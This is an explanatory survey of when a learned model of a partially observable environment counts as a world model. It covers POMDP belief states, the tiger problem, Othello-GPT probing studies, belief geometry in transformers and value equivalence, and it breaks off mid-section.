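# When a learned model of a hidden environment counts as a world model, and what synthetic transfer tests can show

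## Hidden environments, belief states and models of how a world changes

A world model is, roughly, something inside a system that represents the environment in which the system acts. A chess program that stores the position of every piece has one in a thin sense, while a robot that can predict where a cup will land before pushing it has one in a fuller sense. Researchers disagree about what counts as a world model, especially for systems that see only part of the environment they learn in. To succeed, such a system usually has to keep track of something it can't see, and it can do so in very different ways, from a complete account of how the environment works to a tally that happens to be enough. Developers often train and test these systems in artificial environments, which a program can generate in any number, but it is unclear what a good score in a new environment shows about what the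 system has learned.

### States, observations and beliefs

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives the example of a robot finding its way around a large office building. The robot has a map, but it sometimes overshoots a turn, and its sensors sometimes confuse a corridor with a corner. After a while it may be almost certain that it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, with some chance of the fifth, but unable to determine which floor from what it can currently see.

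A Markov decision process (MDP) describes the easier case, in which a robot always knows where it is. It has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $T(s,a,s')$ that gives the probability of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward function $R(s,a)$ that gives the expected immediate payoff. The current state and the next action determine the probabilities of what happens next, so knowing the earlier history adds no information. A transition model, which many authors call "dynamics", is the function $T$ or a learned approximation of it. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and in an MDP it can map each state to an action.

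A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) adds a set of observations and an observation function $O(s',a,o)$, the probability of observing $o$ when action $a$ has led to state $s'$. The agent, which chooses the actions, receives $o$ but never $s'$. A policy based only on the latest observation would take the same action in every corridor that looks the same, so the agent needs some memory. The full history of actions and observations grows without limit. The single most probable location leaves out how certain the agent is, which matters because a robot that is 51% sure of its floor should perhaps look for a landmark, while one that is 99% sure should continue its errand. Kaelbling and colleagues have the agent keep a belief state $b$, a probability distribution over all possible states given everything observed and done so far.

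After each action $a$ and observation $o$, the agent computes a new belief $b'$ from the old one:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

For each possible new state, the sum adds up the transition probabilities from every old state, weighted by the old belief in each. Bayes' rule then updates this prediction using the observation. Multiplying by $O$ gives more weight to states in which the actual observation was likely, and the denominator rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1.

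A small example shows both steps. A corridor has four cells, numbered from west to east. The third is the goal, and the others look identical. When the robot tries to move east, it succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves west. If it runs into the end of the corridor, it stays where it is. The robot starts in one of the three ordinary cells, each equally likely. It tries to move east and does not see the goal. Its belief now assigns probabilities of 0.100, 0.450 and 0.450 to cells 1, 2 and 4. After a second attempt to move east, again without seeing the goal, these become 0.100, 0.164 and 0.736. Although every observation has been the same, the belief now favors cell 4, because a robot in cell 2 would probably have reached the goal.

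An agent can choose its actions from its belief alone, without keeping its history. Each new belief depends only on the old belief, the action and the observation, so discarding the history loses no information about the present state. The belief is also enough to compute an action's expected reward, $\sum_s b(s)R(s,a)$. Beliefs therefore behave as the states of a new MDP, which the agent observes fully because it computes the belief itself. Kaelbling and colleagues note that an optimal policy for this "belief MDP", run together with a correct updater, is optimal for the original problem. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, restates the result more broadly, saying that an exact belief is enough to predict future observations and to compute the best achievable value under any reward that depends on the hidden state.

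The result holds for a known POMDP, where the agent has correct transition, observation and reward models. An exact belief is sufficient for optimal action, but a particular task may need much less.

### The tiger problem

The tiger problem, also from Kaelbling and colleagues, illustrates the gap. An agent stands in front of two closed doors. A tiger is behind one and a reward is behind the other, with equal chances either way. The agent receives a reward of 10 for opening the safe door and a penalty of 100 for opening the tiger's door. It can also listen, which carries a penalty of 1 and correctly indicates the tiger's side 85% of the time. Listening does not change the tiger's location. Once the agent opens a door, the tiger moves behind one of the two doors at random and a new round begins.

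Let $p$ be the believed probability that the tiger is on the left, which starts at 0.5. Listening doesn't move the tiger, so the belief update only needs Bayes' rule. Hearing "left" once raises $p$ to 0.85, and hearing it twice raises $p$ to $0.85^2/(0.85^2+0.15^2)$, or about 0.970. Hearing "left" once and "right" once returns $p$ to 0.5. Opening the right-hand door has an expected payoff of $10p - 100(1-p)$.

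| Heard so far | Lefts minus rights | Belief that the tiger is on the left | Expected payoff of opening the right-hand door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.5 | −45 |
| Left | 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| Left, left | 2 | 0.970 | +6.7 |
| Left, right | 0 | 0.5 | −45 |

After hearing "left" once, opening the right-hand door is better than opening the left, but it has an expected loss of 6.5, while listening again loses only 1. The best long-run policy is to keep listening until one side has been heard two more times than the other.

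Opposite sounds cancel in every sequence, as they do in the last row. Each "left" multiplies the odds that the tiger is on the left by 0.85/0.15, about 5.7, and each "right" divides them by the same number. The odds after any run of sounds are therefore 5.7 raised to the power of lefts minus rights, regardless of the order or total number of sounds. An agent can play perfectly with just a counter that goes up by one for "left", down by one for "right" and back to zero after a door opens. The agent opens the right-hand door at plus two and the left-hand door at minus two. With this strategy, a round takes about 2.7 listens on average and earns about 4 points after the penalty for listening.

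Kaelbling and colleagues extract this counter mechanically from the full solution, as a graph in which each observation moves the agent from one node to the next. They point out that it uses the least memory an agent needs to act optimally. The counter does not contain the reliability of 0.85, although that figure determined its threshold. With a reliability of 0.65, the lead would have to be five.

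### A belief, an update rule and a model one can question

Asking whether the counting agent has a model of the doors conflates three things, and a neural network that plays the game well may have some of them without the others.

The current belief is the agent's estimate of how things stand now. In a network, it sits in the activations, the internal numbers that change with each input. In the counter, it is a reading such as plus one. The update rule turns the old estimate and the new observation into the next estimate. In a network, it sits in the weights, which normally stay fixed after training. In the counter, it is "add one for left". A transition model that one can query is different from both. It returns the probable consequences of any action from a given state, including actions that the agent did not take and would never take.

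A program that evaluates the belief formula literally has all three, because $T$ appears in the formula and one can call it with any action. But a network trained for reward need not evaluate the formula literally. The counting agent has a reading and a rule for changing it, but no part that could be used to predict what would happen if the agent opened the left-hand door now.

Recorded data can hide the difference. Suppose that a network learns to predict what comes next from recordings of the best tiger policy. In those recordings, the right-hand door opens only after "left" has been heard two more times than "right", and opening it gives a reward of 10 about 97% of the time. A network that learned only that the right-hand door is usually rewarded would fit the recordings very well, but it would be badly wrong about opening that door at the start of a round, when the chance of the reward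 is one half. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, express the difference as one between the probability of future observations given the history, $P(o \mid h)$, and their probability when someone sets the action from outside, $P(o \mid h, do(a))$. Kim concludes from the theory of causal inference that a model trained only to predict observed transitions need not be right about alternative actions, unless it also has data from interventions or further assumptions.

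### From small-scale models to "world models"

Craik (1943), in *The Nature of Explanation*, proposed that thought works by imitation. A person translates outside events into symbols, reasons from these symbols to others, and translates the result back into a prediction. He compared this to Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys on levers that looks nothing like the sea but combines oscillations so that its output follows the height of the water. A model in this sense is any physical system with a "relation-structure" similar to that of the process it imitates. An organism that carried in its head a "small-scale model" of external reality and of its own possible actions could try out alternatives before committing to one. Most of the benefits Craik lists come from being able to work out what an action would do.

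Early AI researchers built such models by hand. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* recounts how SHRDLU, a program of the late 1960s, used one to answer questions about a tabletop of toy blocks, and how such models failed to scale to realistic settings. It adds that the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them by the late 1980s, remarking that the world is its own best model.

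*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the learned world model to two 1990 papers, by Richard Sutton and Jürgen Schmidhuber, neither of which cites the other. Both belong to reinforcement learning, in which a system improves its policy by trial and error from rewards, and both add a learned model that supplies simulated experience. Sutton's *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* describes a system called Dyna, whose world model is a separate component "intended to mimic the one-step input-output behavior of the real world." In a maze of 6 by 9 cells, Dyna took imagined steps, generated by this model, between real ones. With 100 imagined steps for every real one, it generally followed the optimal path by its fourth trip to the goal. Halfway through the second trip, a version without imagined steps had learned only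 the last move before the goal, while the version with them had worked out most of a route. Dyna received its exact location at every step, which Sutton lists among the limitations, so the maze was not a hidden environment.

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) did much to popularize the phrase "world model". It describes a system that learned from raw images. One network compresses each video frame into a short code $z$. A second, recurrent network carries a hidden state $h$ from step to step and learns to output a probability distribution over the next code, $P(z_{t+1} \mid a_t, z_t, h_t)$. A controller turns $z$ and $h$ into an action $a$. The controller has only 867 parameters, compared with about 422,000 in the recurrent network.

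Ha and Schmidhuber's model has all three of the things that the tiger problem separates. The hidden state $h$ is the running record, the recurrent network's weights contain the rule that updates it, and anyone can query the predicted distribution by putting in a different action $a_t$. However, $h$ may not be a belief state, because it was trained to help predict the next image code, which doesn't guarantee a correct distribution over hidden states. In a car-racing game, a controller that saw only the current frame's code scored 632 on average, with a wide spread, and one that also saw $h$ scored 906, where 900 counts as solving the game. The second controller chose its actions directly from the code and $h$, without comparing imagined futures. In a shooting game, Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller entirely inside the recurrent network's own predictions and then moved it to the real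 game, so the network had to serve as a simulator. Good driving in the racing game is evidence that the record is useful, but much weaker evidence about how well the network would do as a simulator.

Since then, the term "world model" has spread well beyond this design. Yu and colleagues count at least six kinds of object that now go by the name, including video predictors, interactive simulators and generators of training data. They distinguish a narrow definition, which requires a world model to support reasoning about what effects actions would have, from a broad one that includes anything that predicts or generates future states. *World Models* (2026), a survey that shares its title with Ha and Schmidhuber's paper, reports that the term has no universally accepted definition but keeps a fairly precise meaning in model-based reinforcement learning, where it refers to a learned transition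 model together with a reward predictor.

Other definitions are broader or narrower. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) includes any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that helps with understanding, prediction or decisions, so a bare record of the state would qualify. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) requires a compressed model of how the physical world changes from state to state. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) separates explicit world models, which learn a dynamics function that can be run forward, from implicit ones, whose predictive structure is spread through a network that does not expose such a function. A claim that a system has a world model is therefore only as clear as its statement of whether the term means a record of the state, a transition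 model, or a model that carries over to something new.

### Two senses of "general"

"Carries over" is ambiguous because the environment and the task can change independently. Zhu's notation separates the environment $e$ from the task $g$: the transition probabilities $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, e)$ depend on the environment, and the reward $r_g(s_t,a_t)$ depends on the task.

A model is task-general if it models one environment and serves many tasks there. The office robot's floor plan, for example, is as useful for delivering post as for finding the fire exit. Oh describes this benefit in writing that an agent can reuse one dynamics model by redefining its goals or rewards, without learning the dynamics again. A model, or a way of building models, is environment-general if it works in environments that the system did not encounter in training. The floor plan is not environment-general, because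 it is no use in the next building. A robot that could map any office block would have an environment-general way of building models, even if it only ever delivered post. Evidence for one kind of generality is therefore not evidence for the other, although using the word "general" for both makes them easy to confuse.

In Zhu's set-up, the agent has to infer which environment $e$ it is in from its own history. Formally, one can treat $e$ as a part of the hidden state that stays constant during an episode. The agent can then handle a new environment by updating its belief, provided it gave that environment some probability from the outset. An environment to which it gave no probability is a different and harder problem.

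Most of the experiments take place in artificial environments. A synthetic family is a set of environments or tasks that one generator produces with varying settings. The racing game is one, since it draws a new random track for each trial. Ha and Schmidhuber's average score of 906 comes from 100 such trials. These are held-out instances, meaning new cases from the generator that also supplied the training data. A held-out family would come from a generator that played no part in training. Ha and Schmidhuber didn't test the racing model on one, and they trained a fresh world model for the shooting game. Their score shows that the driver copes with new bends, but it gives no direct evidence that the driver could handle a car with different steering, let alone a different game.

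### The question and four answers to it

People currently hold four views on when a system that has learned in a hidden environment has a world model of it, and on how much evidence success on new synthetic cases adds. Depending on their view, they interpret the same facts differently, whether those facts are a high reward, a failed or successful transfer, or behaviour that looks planned.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, count an internal record of the current state as a world model, subject to conditions that rule out trivial cases. They do not require the network to be able to simulate the results of actions. Kim holds that a model should serve its task, so its internal state should keep what the task requires, and keeping more does not make it better. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain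 world models*, use the term to mean an approximate transition model. They prove that an agent competent at a sufficiently wide range of multi-step goals in a fully observed environment must have such a model encoded in its policy. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends this result to hidden environments. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) identifies a large pretrained network's world model by how the network extrapolates from a small amount of information to answer new questions.

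## The view that an internal record of the hidden state is enough

Li and colleagues require less of a network than the other views do. Its activations must encode the current state of the environment in a form that a simple function can read, and its output must depend on that encoding.

The argument that an internal record is enough starts from the belief state, the probability distribution over hidden states given past observations and actions. An exact belief state is enough for optimal action, so a network that computes one from raw observations has extracted all the useful information in its history. How the network then uses the belief depends on the task, so on this view the use is not part of what makes it a world model. Similarly, a floor plan with a moving dot on it is a model of the building whether or not anyone uses it to plan a route.

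Another argument is that accurate prediction alone doesn't show that a system has a world model. A program could predict tic-tac-toe positions perfectly by looking up each sequence of moves in a table, and Li and colleagues see little use in saying that such a program has a model of the game. They examine a network's internals instead, because people who argue about world models usually want to know how a system works and whether it will keep succeeding outside the test. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a thought experiment in which something that receives only the moves of your board game begins to call out legal moves, and you then find two sorts of seeds laid out in a grid that matches the current position. You would naturally conclude that it keeps track of the board and bases its calls on it. If you moved a seed and the calls changed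 to suit the new position, you would have little reason to doubt that conclusion.

### World, observation, network and read-out

Li and colleagues express this intuition as a diagram, which they illustrate with a robot vacuum cleaner. The world $W$ is the living room. The camera is the observation function $\alpha$, which turns the room into an image in the input space $X$. The network turns the image into motor commands in the output space $Y$. Cutting the network at some layer gives a first part $f_1$, which turns the image into activations $Z$, and a second part $f_2$, which turns the activations into commands.

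The world model $M$ is something much simpler than the room, namely the robot's position on a floor plan. It comes with two functions. A modeling function $\varphi_1$ goes from the room straight to the position on the plan, and a read-out $g$ goes from the activations to the same plan. The network contains the model if both routes end in the same place for every state $w$ of the room:

$$\varphi_1(w) = g(f_1(\alpha(w)))$$

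Both functions have to be simple, or the definition would be trivial to satisfy. If $g$ could be any function, it could work out the robot's position from the image by itself, and its success would reveal little about the network. Researchers therefore often require $g$ to be linear, a weighted sum of activations. If $\varphi_1$ could be any function, we could call whatever $g$ returns the "model". For a world that nobody can write down mathematically, Li and colleagues suggest limiting $\varphi_1$ to functions that a person can describe, though they admit this is vague. They also accept approximate equality, in which case the model explains only part of what the network does.

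The diagram fits a state better than a belief. A robot can form different beliefs about two identical rooms if it has observed different parts of them. So in a hidden environment, researchers should usually look in the activations for the belief, which depends on the observations as well as on the world.

### What "learned", "emergent" and "causal" rule out

Sometimes the input already contains the model, and the network merely preserves it. Li and colleagues therefore call a world model "learned" only if no function as simple as the read-out can recover it from the raw input. Simple counts of which words occur together, for example, contain a rough linear map of relations such as country and capital, so finding geography in a language model's activations doesn't show that the network derived it. Li and colleagues raise this doubt about a well-known study by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who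 read the coordinates of named places from the activations of the Llama 2 language models.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tests a related shortcut, predicting coordinates from the spelling of place names. A predictor given only short runs of letters from each name reached an $R^2$ (the share of variation in the coordinates that it explains) of 0.61 for places around the world and 0.46 for places in the United States. The published read-outs explained 63% to 77% of the remaining variation. For places in New York City, spelling alone reached 0.33, while the published read-outs scored 0.22 and 0.36. Spelling could therefore account for the New York City result but not the world result. The original worry about word counts remains, since they probably contain more geographic information than spelling does.

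The same point holds for dynamics, by a theorem that Floris Takens published around 1980. Suppose that $n$ numbers fix the state of a system that changes smoothly and without randomness, and that a sensor reports a single number at each step. One reading is generally not enough to determine the state, but under mild conditions a window of $2n+1$ successive readings corresponds to it one-to-one and smoothly. A pendulum's state, for example, consists of its angle and its speed. Even if the sensor reports only the angle, five readings in a row are enough to fix both, because the change between readings depends on the speed. Now suppose that a network is trained to predict the next reading, and its activations contain a faithful image of the hidden dynamics. Li and colleagues point out that this may look like an incredible feat of learning, although the network might only have kept its last few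 inputs. The image in the raw window can be heavily distorted, so a linear read-out may miss it where a flexible one succeeds. This explanation therefore deserves more weight when the read-out is more flexible.

The counter that plays the tiger problem perfectly fails this condition if read-outs are linear, because within a round its count, the number of left sounds minus the number of right sounds, is a linear function of the sounds themselves. The agent therefore has no learned world model under this definition, although its count determines the exact belief and every move. That verdict seems reasonable, since the agent only counts, but it means that a record can be good enough for perfect play and still not meet the definition.

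A world model can also be a trivial consequence of the task. A network trained to output the sentiment of a text must contain that sentiment in some layer. Li and colleagues call a world model "emergent" only if no equally simple function of the output yields it. They do not mean that it appears suddenly during training, another common sense of the word.

A model that is both learned and emergent may still have no effect on the network's output. When a layer has hundreds or thousands of activations, some linear function of them may well match an aspect of the world that the later layers ignore. Li and colleagues call a model "causal" if it determines some varying aspect of the output, so that changing the encoding changes that aspect predictably. In their example, from 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews and found a single neuron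 that tracked the reviewer's sentiment. The network wrote negative text when they fixed this neuron at zero and positive text when they fixed it at one. Sentiment alone doesn't determine the next character, so this is a partial model. A "causally complete" model would determine the whole output. Li and colleagues think such a model may be possible for synthetic tasks but is unlikely for a system like ChatGPT.

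A general-purpose language model may use a world model in only some of the situations it deals with. In 2021 Belinda Li and colleagues gave a language model English descriptions of a series of actions in a narrow domain, and found evidence that its activations represented the resulting state. Nothing suggests that the network uses this representation when it reads about something else. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call this a "local world model", meaning that the diagram holds only for a subset $W'$ of the world, and they speculate that it may be the most one can hope to find in a general-purpose system. The definition sets no lower limit on the size of $W'$, so claiming that a system has a local world model is not very informative until someone specifies where the model stops working.

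### Othello-GPT

*Emergent World Representations* (2022), three of whose six authors later wrote these criteria, reported an experiment with the board game Othello that remains the standard test case. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change color. Because a disc can change color many times, a list of moves does not directly show the position.

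The researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, only to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. They didn't give it the rules or tell it that there was a board, and there are far too many possible games to memorize. They then trained probes, simple functions that read a chosen quantity from a network's activations. Probes that were small neural networks recovered whether a square was black, white or empty with 88% to 98% accuracy. When the researchers changed the activations to match a different board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the new board. Editing a single layer had an effect, but editing several worked better, probably because unedited activations from earlier moves kept supplying information about the real board.

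The edits are strong evidence that the network uses something that corresponds to the board, but the probe results were more open to question. Linear probes had reached only 76% to 79% accuracy, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains the worry that a nonlinear probe may itself compute the board from the activations. Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg largely removed this worry in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). They labeled each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, and linear probes then worked almost perfectly. Whether a move is legal depends on whose discs it traps, not on their absolute color. Turning "mine" into "black" requires combining it with whose turn it is, which a linear probe cannot do because it only computes a weighted sum. A researcher who had tried only linear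 probes for black and white would have wrongly concluded that the network had a poor record of the board.

Garg's October 2026 re-examination comes close to directly testing whether the record is learned. It compares the probes with a baseline that records which player placed each disc and when, but does not apply any flips.

| Labels for each square | Baseline without flips | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
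|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white or empty | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Mine, theirs or empty | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The linear probe for black and white does worse than the baseline, so its accuracy is no evidence that the network keeps track of flips. The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" recovers 92% of what the baseline misses, which is the best available reason to think the network computes the effect of flips. Garg notes that a baseline that guessed at flips with rough rules would score higher than 0.81 and leave less to explain. Such a baseline would still need to be very good to approach 0.99.

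The evidence that the record is causal has also become stronger. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) edited the encoded board in 1,000 positions, flipping or removing discs, and compared the moves the network then predicted with those that were legal on the edited board. The number of errors was close to zero, even after several edits at once. But they tried a range of edit strengths for every position, so a single fixed strength might do less well. They also found that the probes' 192 separate directions, one for each combination of square and label, can be rebuilt from one vector per square and one per label. The vectors for the squares form a curved surface on which the rows and columns of the board are visible. Craik's "relation-structure" is a fair description of this, since these vectors are arranged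 much like the squares themselves. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and report that all of them learned the board layout, with up to 99% accuracy on a test that needed no labeled boards.

In 2024 Jennifer Lin and colleagues argued in a LessWrong post that the network had "learned a bag of heuristics" for updating this record. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, describe one of the post's findings: after a move traps a line of discs, a neuron in an early layer becomes active and flips those discs in the encoded board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) searches for more such neurons by fitting a small decision tree to each neuron's activity. Li and colleagues' definition of a world model concerns what the activations encode, not how the network computes it,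 so under that definition the heuristics are not evidence against a world model, although some people take them to be. The way the network updates its record still affects how far one should trust it, because a collection of local rules may fail on unusual positions where a general procedure would not. Li and colleagues accept that the network combines a model of the board with brittle heuristics.

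The record is also uneven. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) found that squares that make no difference to the next legal move are harder to read from the activations than squares that do, and that the gap widens in deeper layers. To find the cause, they split up the training signal. The part that comes from predicting the next move trains the network to represent only the squares that matter for that move. The network still learns the others, because later predictions draw on earlier activations and because it uses the same weights at every position in the game. This fits Keyon Vafa and colleagues' finding that the network tends to confuse boards with the same legal moves. It also means that the training objective shaped the record, so the record is not a neutral copy of the board.

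### Belief geometry in transformers

In Othello the moves fix the board, so an ideal observer is never uncertain about the state. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, studied processes in which some uncertainty always remains. They used hidden Markov models, which work like POMDPs without actions or rewards. At each step, a hidden state changes at random and emits a visible symbol, or token. An observer updates its belief about the state after each token, as in a POMDP.

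One of their processes, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. Each state mostly emits its own token, and the process usually stays in the same state. With the probabilities Shai and colleagues used, the belief changes as follows.

| Tokens so far | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| A, A | 0.975 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
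| A, B | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |
| B, A | 0.593 | 0.355 | 0.052 |

In the tiger problem the order of the sounds makes no difference, so a counter is enough. Here the order of the tokens matters, as the last two rows show, and no fixed number of recent tokens determines the belief exactly. The belief consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. Each token maps the whole triangle onto a smaller, distorted triangle pulled towards one corner. After many tokens, the possible beliefs lie in many levels of nested triangles, which form a fractal.

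Shai and colleagues trained a small four-layer transformer, with 64 activations per position in each layer, to predict the next token. They then used linear regression to predict the exact belief from the last layer's activations. The activations contained a flat, two-dimensional picture of the fractal, which became sharper during training. A regression fitted on a fifth of the inputs worked nearly as well on the rest. To check that the method could not produce a fractal from anything, the researchers shuffled which input each belief belonged to. The regression then put every point near the center of the triangle.

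The fractal from Mess3 does not meet Li and colleagues' condition for an emergent model. Each of the three states gives the tokens different probabilities, in a way that allows the belief to be recovered linearly from the next-token probabilities. The belief can therefore be read from the output of any network that gives the right probabilities, and the task almost forces the fractal to appear.

For this reason the other process, RRXOR, is more informative. It emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and then repeats. An observer who knows the position in the cycle would predict 0 and 1 with equal probability in three situations: before the first bit, after a first bit of 0, and after a first bit of 1. The observer's beliefs in these situations differ only in what they imply about later bits. RRXOR has 36 distinct beliefs, many of which share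 a next-token prediction in this way. Shai and colleagues measured the distances between the transformer's representations of pairs of beliefs. These matched the distances between the true beliefs with an $R^2$ of 0.95, but the distances between next-token predictions with an $R^2$ of only 0.31. The network had kept distinctions that don't affect the next token, presumably because they help predict later tokens.

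Shai and colleagues found the RRXOR beliefs only in all the layers taken together, not in any single layer. They also mention a hand-built transformer that solves RRXOR perfectly without encoding the beliefs linearly, so a failed linear probe does not prove that a network has no record of them. They edited no activations, so they could not tell whether the network uses the beliefs, and they did not test whether it computes them by anything like Bayes' rule. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) proposes that the attention mechanism, through which a transformer combines information from earlier tokens, allows only a modified version of ideal updating. In Cao and colleagues' summary of such work, the network adds up small corrections from each earlier token.

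### Larger models and interacting agents

Those transformers were tiny and had been trained only on the process in question. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, tested six openly available language models, the largest with about nine billion parameters, without further training. They prompted each model with 20,000 letters generated by a hidden Markov model and repeated this for 40 processes. They designed 30 of the processes themselves, so that these were unlikely to be in the models' training data. Predictions improved for the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then leveled off. After that, linear probes recovered the beliefs from the best layer with an $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99.

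Those figures somewhat overstate how well the models represent the hidden state. When Balcells and colleagues replaced the prompts with sequences in which each letter depended at most on the one before, probes for the original process's beliefs still scored surprisingly well in three of the four families of processes. Better evidence comes from comparing the two kinds of sequence. For most processes, the real sequences gave higher scores than the substitutes, and the size of the difference varied as the theory predicted. Behavior alone would not have shown whether the models track the hidden state, because in the four processes that the paper shows in detail, the predictions of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, were about as accurate as those of a rule that looks at only the last four to eleven letters.

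Balcells and colleagues also edited the encoded beliefs. Edits in the last third of the layers changed the models' predictions to those the new belief implied, while inserting a random belief did not. Changing a belief usually changes the next-token prediction too, so the effect could come entirely from the part of the encoding that determines that prediction. It is still unclear whether the rest of the belief influences later predictions. They had also chosen processes that the models predict nearly optimally, so the results are little evidence of how often such records form in general.

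Even so, the result is a clear example of Li and colleagues' local world model, because the network forms a record of one process while reading the prompt. The result also shows that a network can form records of many unfamiliar processes with the same weights, which is a modest form of environment-generality.

The view also faces a problem of scale. A full probability distribution over Othello boards would need far more numbers than a network has activations, as Shai and colleagues acknowledge, so a network must compress its beliefs about any complicated environment. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) describes one way to do this. If a process consists of parts that are independent in the right sense, a network can keep a separate belief about each part. The total count of numbers it needs is then the sum of the counts for each part rather than their product.

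Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, extend this to agents that respond to each other, where each agent's actions are the other's observations. They prove that beliefs about the agents that start out independent stay independent for an observer who sees every action. For five agents passing messages around a ring, a single joint belief has 59,048 dimensions, while the separate beliefs together have 40. In transformers trained on rings of three to five agents, the number of dimensions in use matched the separate beliefs almost exactly. In a loop of two agents, replacing the network's belief about one agent and leaving the other unchanged moved the prediction about 98% of the way to the correct new one. This reduction in dimensions depends on full observation. When the researchers hid one agent's actions in another process, the exact belief grew from 8 dimensions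 to about 22, and the trained networks also needed more dimensions. Compact records may therefore be harder to achieve in a hidden environment, where much of what happens is unobserved.

### What a record leaves out

A hidden Markov model has no actions, so a network can perfectly represent beliefs about the model's hidden state, including their fractal structure, without representing what would happen if someone intervened. In a POMDP, the formula for updating a belief combines the old belief $b$ with the transition function $T$. A probe for the belief tests whether the network has $b$, and the result can be perfect whatever the network has learned about $T$.

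Li and colleagues leave the effects of actions to future work and call a joint definition of states, actions and results an important extension. A defender of their view can add that if a record stays accurate from step to step, the network must have some rule for updating it. In Othello-GPT, this rule does much of what a transition model would do. One can append any legal move to the game, let the network process it and read the resulting board with a probe. The network can therefore simulate a single move, though nobody designed it to. Its training games covered the possible choices well because their moves were random.

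The agents that Ehrlich and colleagues studied come closer to the case of intervention. In their loops, the belief about one agent depends on the other's action only as an input. Observing an action and imposing it from outside should therefore lead to the same belief, at least for actions that occur in the training data. This applies to the exact beliefs, but the transformer only predicts the joint sequence and never acts, and the experiments inserted new beliefs, not new actions.

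There is less evidence that networks represent rules than that they represent states. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) credits Othello-GPT with a hidden internal model of the game's rules as well as of the board. Cao and colleagues found that linear probes could distinguish legal moves from illegal ones, and could also identify whether an illegal move used an occupied square, trapped no discs or was played out of turn. This shows that the network registers a violation after it happens. Cao and colleagues leave to future work whether changing that signal would change what the network does. The total probability that the network gives to illegal moves stays low but rises during the game, to about 7% by move 58.

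Cao and colleagues describe a comparison from Vafa's 2024 work that further challenges this view. A version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games, in which players choose moves strategically, did not treat identical boards as the same state. It would predict a move after one opening but not after another that led to the same position. When the researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of the games it produced were invalid. The version trained on random games did not have these faults. Replacing a move is an intervention, and it leads to positions that were rare in the championship network's training games. Cao and colleagues conclude that a network can rely on memorized patterns from its training games even when its legal-move predictions and the board a probe recovers from it are both almost perfect.

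## The view that a model need only serve its own task

On the view that a model need only serve its own task, the counter that plays the tiger problem perfectly is good enough, even though it is not a learned world model under Li and colleagues' definition. Every useful model leaves things out. Zhu gives the example of a mathematical model of the atmosphere, which keeps the aspects of the physical system that matter for forecasting the weather. Kim applies the same idea to learned internal states, where leaving things out matters because networks have limited capacity. If a robot's network uses some of that capacity to reproduce the pattern of the carpet, it has less for the position of the furniture. On this view, one can't judge a model without knowing its task, and a "general world model" that serves every task is the wrong standard for any real system.

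### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made the idea precise for agents that plan by estimating values. The value of a state is the total reward an agent can expect from it under a given policy, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$. To compute values, the agent starts from a guess $v$ and improves it repeatedly with the Bellman update:

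$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r(s,A) + \gamma\, v(S')\,\right]$$

Here $A$ is the action that the policy $\pi$ chooses in state $s$, and $S'$ is the next state according to the model. The transition model affects the plan only through this average. Grimm and colleagues therefore call two models value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions $v$ if both produce the same update for every policy and function in those sets.

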